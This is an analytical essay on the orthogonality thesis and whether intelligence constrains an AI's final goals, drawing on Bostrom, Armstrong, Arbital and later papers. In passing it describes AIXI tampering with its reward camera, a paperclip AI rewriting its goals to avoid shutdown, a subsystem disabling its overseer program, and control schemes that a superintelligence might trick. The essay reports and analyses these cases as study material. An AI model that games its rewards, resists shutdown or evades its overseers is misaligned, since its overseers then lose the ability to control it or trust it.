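# Does not knowing how AGI will be built justify confidence that its intelligence puts no limits on its goals?

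## The orthogonality thesis and four ways to read it

The orthogonality thesis holds, roughly, that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2012. The thesis has since served as a premise in arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity, because if a very capable machine could have nearly any goal, its capability does not guarantee that it will behave well.

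Most of the debate concerns machines whose design nobody yet knows. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system at least as able as humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence would be far more able than any human. Suppose a forecaster learns that an AI some company will switch on years from now will be superintelligent, but not who will build it, how, or for what. Should this change her estimate of what the AI will want? One adviser tells her to relax, since a mind that clever will see what is right. Another cites the orthogonality thesis and tells her that the AI's superintelligence is no evidence about its goals. Whether the thesis supports the second adviser depends on which of several claims the term refers to.

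### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Stuart Armstrong (2013), his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended the thesis at greater length in *General purpose intelligence*. He would have preferred the word "efficiency", because he was concerned with whether a system achieves its goals in varied situations, whatever goes on inside it.

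Neither definition requires good sense about what is worth wanting. Bostrom illustrates this with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan superbly and therefore be highly intelligent in the sense relevant to the thesis.

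A critic may feel that this definition settles the matter in advance, and Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* acknowledges that the thesis presupposes the definition. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI, replies that refusing to call a machine with foolish aims "intelligent" would not change how powerful it is. That reply seems right for anyone trying to predict what such a machine would do, but someone could still argue that skill at planning brings other faculties with it.

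An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. In Bostrom's example, people usually file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they enjoy it. Deciding whether a machine has goals at all is harder. Armstrong's informal test is that if a system brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions, those outcomes are among its goals. By this test, a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has making ice cream as a goal.

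The thesis covers only final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Bostrom pairs it with a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. Examples are staying in existence, acquiring resources and improving one's technology, which help with nearly any project. So even on Bostrom's view, we know something about the machine's likely instrumental goals, though its final goals remain in dispute.

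### Bostrom's statement and its hedges

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. The axes are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, and possible agents can vary freely along both. In his wording, "more or less" any final goal could "in principle" go with "more or less" any level of intelligence.

The words "in principle" limit the claim to logical possibility. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build one.

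"More or less" allows for exceptions. A very dim system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong calls the thesis false if "taken literally". One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it might become, a sentence which that being could never prove. Another is a goal so complex that writing it down would take five planets' worth of material. He therefore restricts the thesis to goals of feasible complexity that do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. This restriction excludes little of practical interest. The thesis still covers Bostrom's stock examples (counting the grains of sand on Boracay, computing digits of pi and making paperclips), as well as caring about human welfare.

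Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence's final goals can sometimes be predicted. If competent designers set out to give it a particular goal, we should expect it to have that goal. If engineers make it by copying a human brain in software, it may inherit the motives of the original. Both predictions are based on how the system was made, not on how intelligent it is.

### Possibility, buildability, independence, default

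At least four claims travel under the one name.

The *possibility claim* is that for almost every final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist. It would be true if each of these goals had one workable design, even if nobody ever built any of them. Bostrom states this claim, and the Arbital entry explicitly notes that it implies nothing about what human researchers would want to build. The entry also distinguishes a strong form, in which an intelligent agent with a given goal need not be more complicated or defective than the goal itself requires. The next section covers Armstrong's main arguments that such agents could exist. Some opponents of the thesis accept the possibility claim. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but argues against the further idea that such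 a goal would survive realistic training, self-modification and competition.

The *buildability claim* is that if people can build superintelligent AI at all, they could build it with almost any final goal. It would be true if developers had at least one feasible method for installing nearly any goal they chose. The possibility claim does not imply this, because a design can be possible even if no process available to humans would produce it. Armstrong put forward the buildability claim in a 2012 draft of his paper, *General purpose intelligence*, and admitted that the orthogonality thesis looks most vulnerable on this point. People would build a superintelligence by some particular method, perhaps directed evolution or repeated self-improvement, and that method might be unable to produce whole classes of goals. In the published version, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence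 puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals, and does not claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build.

Armstrong also names two ways the buildability claim could fail. Under incompleteness, there are large categories of goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have. Under convergence, all such superintelligences would end up with one of a set of goals smaller than the present range of human motives. Convergence is a much stronger claim than incompleteness, and Armstrong finds it much less plausible.

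The *independence claim* concerns the AI systems that people are likely to build. Among those, knowing how intelligent a system is gives no information about its goals. For this to be true, the spread of goals must be the same at every level of intelligence. In symbols, for every goal g,

P(goal is g | high intelligence) = P(goal is g | lower intelligence).

This is a claim about frequencies in the world, and it is the one the forecaster's second adviser needs. The name of the thesis suggests this reading, since statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the name for that reason and accuses people of switching between the readings.

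The last reading, the *default claim*, is that until more is known about how AGI will be built, we should reason as if its intelligence gave us no information about its goals. This is a rule for reasoning under ignorance, so no fact about machines could make it true by itself. It would be correct if present evidence gave no reason to expect goals to differ with intelligence, and if the lack of such a reason entitled us to treat the two as independent. The closest earlier version is what Armstrong's draft calls the "Bayesian" version of the thesis, which holds that, as far as anyone knows now, people could build a superintelligence with more or less any goal. The default claim goes further because it concerns what an observer should expect, not just what people could build. Armstrong thought his version would narrow as researchers learned how AI works. By the eve of the first real AIs, he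 expected it to have more or less collapsed, with particular goals or particular errors the likely outcome.

### A thousand goals

A numerical example shows how much the possibility claim and the independence claim differ. Suppose that 1,000 final goals are each compatible with high intelligence, but that the way people build AI gives ten of them a combined probability of 99% among highly intelligent systems. If the probability is divided equally within each group, each of the ten favoured goals has a probability of 9.9% and each of the other 990 has about 0.001%, so a favoured goal is 9,801 times as likely as an unfavoured one. All 1,000 goals are still possible, but a forecaster who concluded from this that they are equally likely would give the ten favoured goals a combined probability of 1% instead of 99%.

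Whether the independence claim also fails depends on the goals of the less intelligent systems. Suppose that developers' less intelligent systems are spread evenly over all 1,000 goals, so that only 1% of them have one of the ten favoured goals, and that half of all systems are highly intelligent. Before the forecaster knows how intelligent a system is, she should put the chance that it has a favoured goal at 50% (half of 99% plus half of 1%). When she learns that it is highly intelligent, she should raise that to 99%. Intelligence is then strong evidence about goals, even though a highly intelligent system could still have any of the 1,000 goals. The possibility claim therefore does not entail the independence claim.

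If the less intelligent systems instead favour the same ten goals in the same proportions, the forecaster starts at 99%, learns that the system is highly intelligent, and stays at 99%. The independence claim is then true, but she can still predict the system's goals rather well because she knows how people build AI. Independence is compatible with probability being concentrated on a few goals, as long as the concentration does not change with intelligence.

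The same gap exists for moral goals. Dung points out that even if a superintelligence were very likely to have morally good goals, this would not strictly contradict Bostrom's thesis, which requires only that a superintelligence with bad goals be possible. He adds that it would go against the spirit of the thesis and undermine arguments that AI threatens human survival.

### The belief the thesis was meant to dislodge

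Bostrom and Armstrong defended the possibility claim, even though it allows for so much, because they were attacking an opposing view. Armstrong's draft opens by describing that view as an instinctive reaction: "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality", and all will be well. He wanted people who react this way to argue for their view instead of assuming it.

In the published paper, Armstrong calls the view surprisingly common and names academics who hold versions of it. One of them, A. Kornai, starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents or contradict itself. Another, M. R. Waser, holds that certain moralities are attractors, towards which any AI would drift if it started within some mild constraints. Armstrong's first evidence against the view is informal and comes from the history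 of science, where people of great ability have included the humane Darwin, the vindictive Newton and the criminal Shirō Ishii. Some people still hold the view. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a catalogue of reasons people give for not fearing AI, includes the position that very high intelligence is effectively incompatible with immoral goals.

A single coherent example of a superintelligence that is not moral would refute the claim that a superintelligence *must* be moral, however rare such a machine would be. Bostrom draws a similarly modest conclusion, that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence would share the values people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity or benevolent concern for others. He also says that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare, but this is a claim about engineering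 and needs separate evidence.

Armstrong is equally cautious about what the thesis implies in practice. He writes that the first AIs will come from a specific team using specific methods, probably aiming for a narrow range of goals. For such a team, he sees the thesis mainly as a warning that high intelligence will not by itself give an AI good goals.

Participants disagree about what a forecaster can infer about a system's final goals from its intelligence. Some hold that until we know the design, we should treat intelligence as no evidence about those goals. Others reply that if we don't know the design, we can't be confident either that intelligence and goals are independent or that they are connected. A third group expects the building process to link a system's goals to its abilities, because the same training shapes both. A fourth believes that intelligence itself narrows the range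 of goals. Some in this group think it narrows them towards morality, while *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that it narrows them towards the pursuit of ever more intelligence.

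## The case that almost any goal can be combined with high intelligence

Armstrong's "Bayesian" version of the orthogonality thesis relies on present ignorance about AI, but his and Bostrom's main arguments rest instead on the nature of planning and on agents that someone could describe or assemble. If those arguments are sound, they will remain sound even when engineers know exactly how to build AGI.

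### Planning can serve any goal

Bostrom's central reason is that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. Arbital illustrates this with aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people make. Working out how to earn the money would pose no special intellectual difficulty. People would build factories, pay for research that might improve them, and keep growing food so that workers could go on making paperclips. They would need to estimate how many paperclips a given plan would produce and find a plan that produces a lot. A machine that did both as well as people, and acted on the answers without any payment, would be a highly intelligent agent with the final goal of making paperclips.

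On this account, an intelligent agent could pursue for its own sake anything that an equally intelligent agent could pursue as a means. Anyone who rejects this has to name something that an agent making paperclips for their own sake would do worse than one making them for pay. According to Arbital, a lack of curiosity wouldn't make it worse at science, because if studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, a machine that plans well will see this and study it.

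Bostrom also argues from the variety of possible minds. The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring because it evolved, but an AI need not care about any of these. This helps correct the habit of imagining every mind as roughly human, but it is a weak argument that any particular mind is possible. Arbital points out that if a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are 2^1,000,000 candidates, so "some mind has property P" has that many chances to be true, but the same reasoning would support the existence of brilliant minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5.

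Arbital concedes that the size of the space of possible minds alone supports only a very weak form of the thesis. The argument from planning is better. A mind with false beliefs about arithmetic would make worse predictions and therefore worse plans, but replacing its preference for human welfare with a preference for paperclips need not change any of its predictions about the physical world.

### Why the thesis does not depend on Hume

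A critic could accept all this and still expect a superintelligence to be good, on the grounds that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn moral truths and that learning them would change what it wanted. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs, even beliefs about what is good, never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, the critic's argument fails. But many philosophers reject his theory, and Bostrom says the thesis does not assume it.

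He describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do. It might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. Or its workings might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires, although its makers could still direct it at any goal. Similarly, he argues that even if fully understanding objective moral facts would motivate anyone, an excellent planner might lack another faculty needed to understand them fully.

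The suggestion about alien minds adds little, because it assumes that people could direct such a system at any goal, which is close to what Bostrom wants to show. The other two suggestions are stronger. To rule them out, the critic must hold that skill at planning always brings moral knowledge, and that no competing desire could outweigh the motivation this knowledge provides. Both claims might be defensible, but neither follows from the observation that intelligent people can sometimes be argued out of bad aims.

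*General purpose intelligence* sets aside philosophers' disputes about moral facts. Armstrong thinks these disputes will not be resolved soon, and that which motivations people could code into an AI is mainly an empirical question. He remarks that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block detonation because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

### From AIXI to a machine that could exist

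Armstrong begins with agents that have no practical limits. His main example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The formula doesn't specify what the reward is for. According to Armstrong, any measurable goal will do, since someone can arrange to reward the agent for achieving it. He also imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that predicts events and advises an obedient agent inside it. Its advice would be equally useful whatever the agent's goal.

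No computer could run AIXI, and nobody can put a computer outside the universe. Armstrong therefore imagines an AIXI-like super-agent with some goal G, whose task is to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G there. It would produce the most effective design that physics allows. The designer doesn't have to be possible, because if the design works, an intelligent agent with goal G can exist.

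Armstrong then lists what someone who denies the thesis must accept. For at least one goal G, all of the following would have to be true:

- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
- A highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years, huge resources and extensive knowledge of AI.
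- A well-resourced human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not do so itself.
- No alien society could do so either.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) could produce a highly efficient agent that follows G.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

He calls these extraordinarily strong claims, and says that the one about human society runs against everything we know about human nature. A commenter on the 2012 draft disagreed, arguing that human societies would accept very few goals over the long term. A footnote in the published paper partly answers this objection by imagining a powerful and truthful being that orders a society to design an algorithm with goal G. The being promises great rewards for success, destruction for failure, and that nobody will ever use the algorithm. The society would then have a strong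 motive to design the algorithm even if it did not adopt G itself. That is enough for the possibility claim, which does not require any society to want G.

The list damages a denier's position less than its length suggests, because Armstrong himself says that the later claims all derive from the first and merely illustrate how strong it is. Someone with a good reason to accept the first could accept the other six without further difficulty. The super-agent argument is also conditional. It shows that a design for G exists if the super-agent succeeds, and someone who thinks no such design exists will predict that it fails. Still, Armstrong makes that prediction look odd, because it is hard to name anything that would stop a designer of unlimited ability from building a good paperclip maker when it could build a good hospital administrator.

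### AIXI maximises a signal

The 2012 draft claimed more for AIXI than the published paper does. It said that AIXI works for any utility function (a function that assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it). A commenter replied that this was false, and Armstrong thanked the commenter and said he would see what he could rescue. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) uses a formal set-up in which each input to the agent consists of an observation and a real-valued reward, and the agent's goal is to maximise the total reward, with later rewards discounted.

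Suppose a programmer wants AIXI to fill a warehouse with paperclips, and rewards it when a camera shows a full warehouse. AIXI could earn the reward by filling the warehouse or by holding a photograph in front of the lens, and nothing in its definition favours filling the warehouse. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a forum post about this problem, says that AIXI would tamper with its own input channel if it had the chance.

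Telling AIXI to care about the warehouse itself does not easily fix this. AIXI represents the world as a mixture of all computable environments, and these need not contain anything labelled "warehouse" or "paperclip", so a goal stated in terms of such objects has nothing fixed to refer to. A contributor to *save the princess a tale of aixi and utility*, a discussion of one proposed fix, judged that the fix would work if AIXI ran on a machine more powerful than any real computer while its environment did not. The contributor thought it would fail in the more reasonable case where the environment is at least as complex as the agent, because AIXI's mixture would then not contain the true state of the environment.

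In the published paper, Armstrong writes about measurable goals and reward signals instead of utility functions. He notes that measuring a goal raises subtle problems about connecting symbols to things, and sets them aside. With goals defined this way, AIXI is still a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently capable agent must be moral, because a version that gets its reward from a camera would do whatever produced that reward. But it does not show that a highly capable agent could care about any given state of the world.

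Arbital accepts that AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, can only have goals that are functions of its sensory data, but replies that the thesis does not require every design to accept every goal. The entry also reports that all specifications so far of agents that can reason about and modify themselves leave the utility function open. As of early 2017, however, the computing time of the most recent of these agents grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the propositions they considered, so no real machine could run them on problems of any interest.

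One commenter on the Arbital entry thought that the only robust argument for the thesis comes from agents with unlimited computing power, and that it doesn't address efficiency. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants the thesis to cover efficient agents. For example, if an agent has to consult its goal throughout its workings, a complicated goal would take up more memory and communication than a simple one. Two equally advanced designs would then perform slightly differently because of their goals.

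The same commenter estimated how much a small handicap would affect the odds in a race between two projects whose productivity typically varies by a factor of two. A project at a 5% disadvantage would still have about a 48% chance of being the more productive one. So the strong form of the thesis, that a paperclip maker need not be any less efficient than other agents, could be strictly false with little effect on who wins.

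### From human goals to superhuman agents

People may be unable to build some designs that are possible in principle, so Armstrong argues separately about what they could build. He begins with human-level AI. The thesis is trivially true of an AI with an explicit utility function, because its designers can replace that function with another. But neural networks, evolved programs and humans don't have a replaceable utility function, so he looks for an argument that covers them as well.

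Armstrong uses the variety of human motives to argue that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If engineers could copy a person's brain in software, the copy would have that person's goals, whether the person was a saint, a serial killer, a firefighter or a conceptual artist. Armstrong thinks other methods could probably also reproduce most human goals, because humans are our only model of general intelligence and we understand their goals best. Designers could then push these goals further, for instance by rewarding the saint for ever more saintly behaviour. More speculatively, they could take a charity worker obsessed with saving lives in distant countries and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe".

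One of Armstrong's proposals relies on the fact that people pursue many more kinds of things as means than as ends. A person with a gun to his head will fill in forms or walk dogs with great care, although all he wants is not to be shot. An employee working for a salary is a milder example. Armstrong suggests building a similar arrangement into a single AI with two parts. One is a simple program that measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the rest of the system if progress stops. The other is a human-level intelligence that wants to survive, so the combined system works hard for G.

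The brain copy is the most convincing of these cases, since it starts from a mind that certainly can exist. The gun-wielding program is less convincing. It counts as an agent with goal G under Armstrong's informal test, which looks at the outcomes a system reliably brings about. But the intelligent part of the system has a motive to disable the program that threatens it, and the more intelligent it is, the more likely it is to succeed. Armstrong suggests that if this part were human-like, it would come to adopt G as its own, as hostages sometimes side with their captors. That may be true of humans, but he gives no reason to expect it of other designs.

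### The oracle argument

For superintelligent AI, Armstrong's central argument uses an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the world, including the consequences of a decision. If people can build both an oracle and a human-level AI with goal G, they can connect the two. The AI then queries the oracle about the consequences of various actions and takes the one that best achieves G. Armstrong concludes that the combined system is a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who denies the thesis must deny that people could build oracles.

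He finds this hard to believe, because every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. Someone who denies that almost any goal can be combined with high intelligence would have to say that people can give this general skill only to AIs with certain goals, and that an AI would lose the skill if its goals changed.

A denier has two other possible replies. He might say that people could not build even a human-level AI with goal G, which would be plausible for some goals. Or he might say that the combined system is not superintelligent. A weak chess player could play perfectly by asking a perfect judge about every legal move, since a position usually offers only a few dozen, but an inventor can't list every possible invention. If the human-level AI can ask only about plans it has thought of, its imagination limits what the combined system can do. The limit disappears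 if the oracle will also answer the question "Which plan would best achieve G?", but then the oracle must be able to search for plans for any goal, and a denier may dispute that people could build one.

Armstrong adds some further tricks. A committee of human-level AIs devoted to G might supervise a superintelligence. People might get a moral AI to work for G for a single day by promising it something good afterwards, switch it off that evening, and start a fresh copy in the morning. Or they might build a superintelligence that cares only about events in a fictional world, such as a game, and trade favours there for advice about the real one. He admits that the one-day trick and the fictional world may feel weaker than the arguments before them, and that whether they work depends on the details of the set-up. He then describes what someone must believe in order to deny the thesis for superintelligent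 AI that people could build:

- For some goal G, an entity with that goal cannot build a superintelligence that shares it, although such a superintelligence could exist and the entity can build superintelligences of other kinds.
- G cannot arise by accident either, and mistakes in design do not greatly widen the range of goals.
- People cannot build oracles or general-purpose planners, or put a superintelligence's planning ability to other uses.
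- A superintelligence will always trick its overseers, however careful they are.
- An algorithm that performs certain actions when its makers will leave it running has no counterpart that performs them when they will switch it off.
- Every such AI will come to care for its own sake about things in the real world.
- Nobody can think of any other trick that would constrain its goals.

A denier might accept several of these for a single reason. One commenter on the draft suggested that whatever ability an AI needs to improve itself beyond some level might also lead it to adopt one particular goal, which would explain many of the items. Armstrong replied that no one knows enough to call this likely. They still disagreed about whether the hypothesis was *very* unlikely. The tricks for controlling an AI also have limits. Armstrong says the committee would work for a moderately superintelligent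 AI but would fail against one that could trick or seduce any group of human-level minds.

### Excluded goals

All these arguments apply to the restricted thesis, which leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to represent. Some goals in the first group refer to intelligence only indirectly. Armstrong's example is an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. This agent has a reason to damage its own abilities, though its goal mentions only other people's opinion. The second group includes goals that are too slow to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to consult each time. Bostrom adds that a system may have a goal only if the goal is properly connected to how the system makes decisions, which also takes processing power.

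Armstrong does not list impossible goals among his exclusions. An agent could, for example, try to disprove a basic rule of classical logic. It would soon realise that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. Arbital instead claims only that building an agent with a given goal need be no harder than pursuing the goal. Nobody could plan effectively to make the number of apples on a table both odd and even, even for a large fee, so Arbital's claim does not imply that an effective agent with that goal is possible.

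A commenter on the draft raised a mathematical problem with "almost any". If a goal is a ranking of all possible states of the world, and there are infinitely many states, then there are uncountably many goals, too many to include in even an infinite list. All finite descriptions would fit in such a list, so an agent that has to store a description of its goal can have only a vanishingly small minority of all possible goals. The commenter proposed the more careful claim that if an agent with a certain goal is possible, a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. This claim doesn't require counting goals, and it still denies that intelligence forces goals to change. It also fits Armstrong's arguments better, since most of them begin with a goal that some agent already has.

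### Agents with a reason to change their goals

Armstrong says he is discussing which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, and he does not try to show that an agent could move freely from one to another. This leaves open whether some agents would give up their goals as they became more intelligent. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström describe agents that would.

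Their paper opens with a story in which programmers build an AI that cares only about paperclips. The AI makes itself more intelligent, and the programmers begin to fear that it will eventually turn them into paperclips. They ask it what would reassure them. The AI could promise to consider their welfare, but it knows that its future self would break the promise once nobody could switch it off, and that the programmers probably know this too. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, because it expects this to produce more paperclips than being switched off would.

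According to the paper, an AI can sometimes serve its current goal by changing it, because other agents may respond to the goal itself. Suppose a villain can read the AI's utility function with a scanner, and will destroy everything the AI values unless it changes that function. Then changing the goal is the best move even by the standards of the old goal. If others responded only to its behaviour, an AI that could make more paperclips by acting differently could simply do so and keep its old goal. The paper argues that an agent will usually have such a reason to change its goal only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its goals.

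Competition could push the change much further. In one model, an AI devotes a fraction p of its utility function to influencing other agents and the remaining 1 − p to everything else. A higher p brings it more resources. If many AIs are competing to survive and cannot agree on a limit, each has to raise p to keep up with the others, and p approaches one. The survivors might all end up with nearly the same goals, though Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. The AIs might agree to cap p, or there might be no single best set of goals, for instance if aggressive agents do well among passive ones but badly among other aggressive ones.

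Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version is that in *any* environment, more or less any goal is compatible with more or less any level of intelligence. The weak version is only that for more or less any such pair, there is *some* environment where they are compatible. These cases count against the strong version, because a more intelligent AI is likely to understand better what it could gain by changing its goals. The weak version is unaffected, since an AI that is by far the most powerful agent around has no need to please anyone. The possibility claim requires only the weak version. The independence claim is more vulnerable, because if AIs develop among powerful rivals, a forecaster could learn something about an AI's goals from how intelligent it is.

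### Geraschenko's dilemma

In a comment on Arbital, *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Anton Geraschenko (2016) doubted whether the thesis, with all its exclusions, still claimed anything. He complained that people defend a version that is true but useless and then rely on one that is useful but implausible. His main example is circular preferences, which defenders of the thesis had told him do not count as goals. If an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, someone could keep charging it a small fee for each swap until its money ran out.

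He then asked which goals do count as part of "goal space". If it contains only the goals that powerful agents can have, the thesis is true by definition. If it contains every goal that our present understanding of intelligence has not ruled out, the thesis is probably false, because further study is likely to rule out more. He compared the argument from the size of the space of minds to arguing that, because there are infinitely many integers, one of them must have two different prime factorisations. A theorem rules this out. He thought that some theorem would probably link high intelligence to a restriction on goals eventually.

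Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has defended the thesis at length, replied that it loses nothing important by excluding circular preferences. He said every argument he knew that relies on the thesis still works with this restriction, because a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser should both still be possible. He agreed that the argument from the size of the space of minds would prove too much by itself. He thought it useful against people who ask what "AI" as such will want, since a claim about all AIs has many chances to be wrong. He relied more on other arguments, particularly that agents have reason to preserve their goals, and on the formal work on self-modifying agents. He said these do not support circular preferences equally well.

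Geraschenko agreed that it is unreasonable to expect all AIs to arrive at the same goal, but said the thesis could be false even if they don't. He still saw no argument that the thesis holds for the agents we ought to care about. According to another comment in the discussion, an agent that tries to keep its preferences may be unable to become powerful while doing so. An agent with circular preferences could be an example.

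The thesis avoids the tautology if "goal" is defined without mentioning which goals intelligent agents have. Following Arbital's story about the aliens, one could define a goal as any way of scoring outcomes for which a capable agent could find good plans if someone paid it to. The thesis is then that an equally capable agent could want high-scoring outcomes for their own sake, which could turn out to be false. This definition excludes circular preferences because no scoring of outcomes can rank tea above coffee, coffee above juice and juice above tea.

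This answers only half of the dilemma, because a future theorem might still exclude goals that meet the definition. Yudkowsky's reply is enough to counter the belief that any superintelligence must be good, but neither it nor the examples of friendly AI and paperclips can establish that almost *every* goal can be combined with high intelligence.

### How far the two claims are established

The case for the possibility claim is strong for simple goals such as making paperclips. Nobody in these exchanges identified anything that a paperclip maker could not work out. For goals in general, the evidence is mostly failures to find an obstacle, and formal agents that no one could run. According to the Arbital entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave significant probability to the possibility that only certain goals remain stable in powerful AIs with limited computing resources. This might happen,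 for instance, because people can properly supervise only goals about the AI's own sensory data. Human-friendly goals might then be unstable. He did not consider this the most likely outcome, but the arguments for the thesis do not rule it out.

The claim that people could build intelligent AI with almost any goal is less well supported. For human-level AI, it is plausible over a wide range of goals if people can copy brains or have similarly good control over a system's goals. For superintelligent AI, it depends on oracles, committees and other devices that nobody has built, and Armstrong does not claim to have proved it.

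Neither claim establishes how probable any goal is. The gun-wielding program would help to show that people could build an AI devoted to counting grains of sand, but not how many developers would want one or how often they would build one by mistake. Predicting what a particular superintelligence will probably do requires either evidence about how people will build it or a rule for assigning probabilities without such evidence.

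## The case that intelligence tells us nothing about goals until the design is known

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will build a superintelligence still needs some expectations about it. According to the default claim, she should for now treat its intelligence as no evidence about its final goals. The arguments for this claim are based on gaps in current knowledge.

### The space of possible minds

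In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky says that asking what AIs will be like or what they will do is a trick question, because it assumes that AIs form a natural class whose members have enough in common for one answer to fit them all. Humans form such a class because they belong to one species and share a brain architecture. "AI" covers a vastly larger range of designs, and Yudkowsky compares the word to a name for everything that isn't a duck. He writes that any two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia.

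The essay also contains an earlier version of Arbital's count of possible minds, limited to those with a specification of a trillion bits or less. The claim that all of them have some property P has about 2^1,000,000,000,000 chances to be false, and the claim that at least one has P has as many chances to be true. A day later, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky wrote the first kind of claim as "All minds m: X(m)" and repeated the warning against it. He wants people to stop saying that all minds, or no minds, will do something, and to ask instead what a particular mind's make-up would cause it to do.

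These "chances" are a count of cases, and turning them into a probability requires a further assumption. If each design independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of lacking P, then with so many designs it would be practically certain that at least one lacked it. But whether one design has P need not be independent of whether the others do. If something about planning itself ruled out a certain goal, it would rule out that goal in every design, however many there were. Yudkowsky himself told Geraschenko that the argument "doesn't finish the story".

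In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky used ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, to illustrate how much living things have in common. One commenter, Phil Goetz, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but thought this example proved nothing. He argued that a shared building block does not make two things alike, since every English document contains the word "the", whether it is a poem or a legal contract.

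The argument supports only one of the four readings of the thesis, the possibility claim, and supports it weakly. It cannot show how common a goal is among possible minds, let alone among those that people will build. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* explicitly allows that most designs might share some property, and suggests that someone who dislikes that property can perhaps find an unusual design without it. That could encourage a designer, but a forecaster would also need to know whether any designer will look for such a design.

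Still, the argument removes one reason for thinking that intelligence reveals goals. People who expect every superintelligence to want the same thing often reach that view by imagining what they would do in its place. Yudkowsky argues that this method samples only a very small region of the space of possible minds. If a superintelligence's goals depend on its design, a forecaster who doesn't know the design can no longer rely on the easiest way of guessing them.

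### Armstrong's Bayesian version

The 2012 draft of *General purpose intelligence* has a short fifth section on what Armstrong calls the "Bayesian Orthogonality thesis". A Bayesian treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in. Armstrong observes that his claims about which AIs people could build are about the future, and that people will learn more as some approaches and research groups gain ground and others fade. They will find out how AIs work in practice, what tasks the AIs will do and what designers want from them. He thinks the critical question is whether designers will be able to give an AI the goals they intend.

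The thesis is that people could build a superintelligence with more or less any goal. Nobody knew in 2012 how AGI would be built, so Armstrong began his statement of the thesis with the words "As far as we know now".

He expected this version to have "pretty much collapsed" by just before the first AIs were built, and likewise by just before the first superintelligent ones. He used "AI" to mean an algorithm that can achieve goals in varied and general situations. Early chess programs would not count, but today's systems offer a first test of his prediction. He also thought better knowledge could bring bad news, because the likely outcome might be a specific unwanted goal caused by a specific error.

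The draft is slightly inconsistent about when our ignorance ends. In the argument leading up to the thesis, our ignorance shrinks gradually as research advances, but according to the thesis itself, we will know no more "until we start building AIs". The gradual account is more plausible, because a forecaster who learns that one approach has fallen out of favour has learned something about which goals to expect, even if nobody has built an AGI.

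Taken literally, the Bayesian version is also very weak. It is a form of the buildability claim qualified by "as far as we know", which covers anything that nobody has ruled out. Someone could accept it and still be 99% sure that every superintelligence people build will be benevolent, as long as the remaining 1% includes the case where people can build one with any goal. To support the default claim, it needs a further premise about how likely the various goals are.

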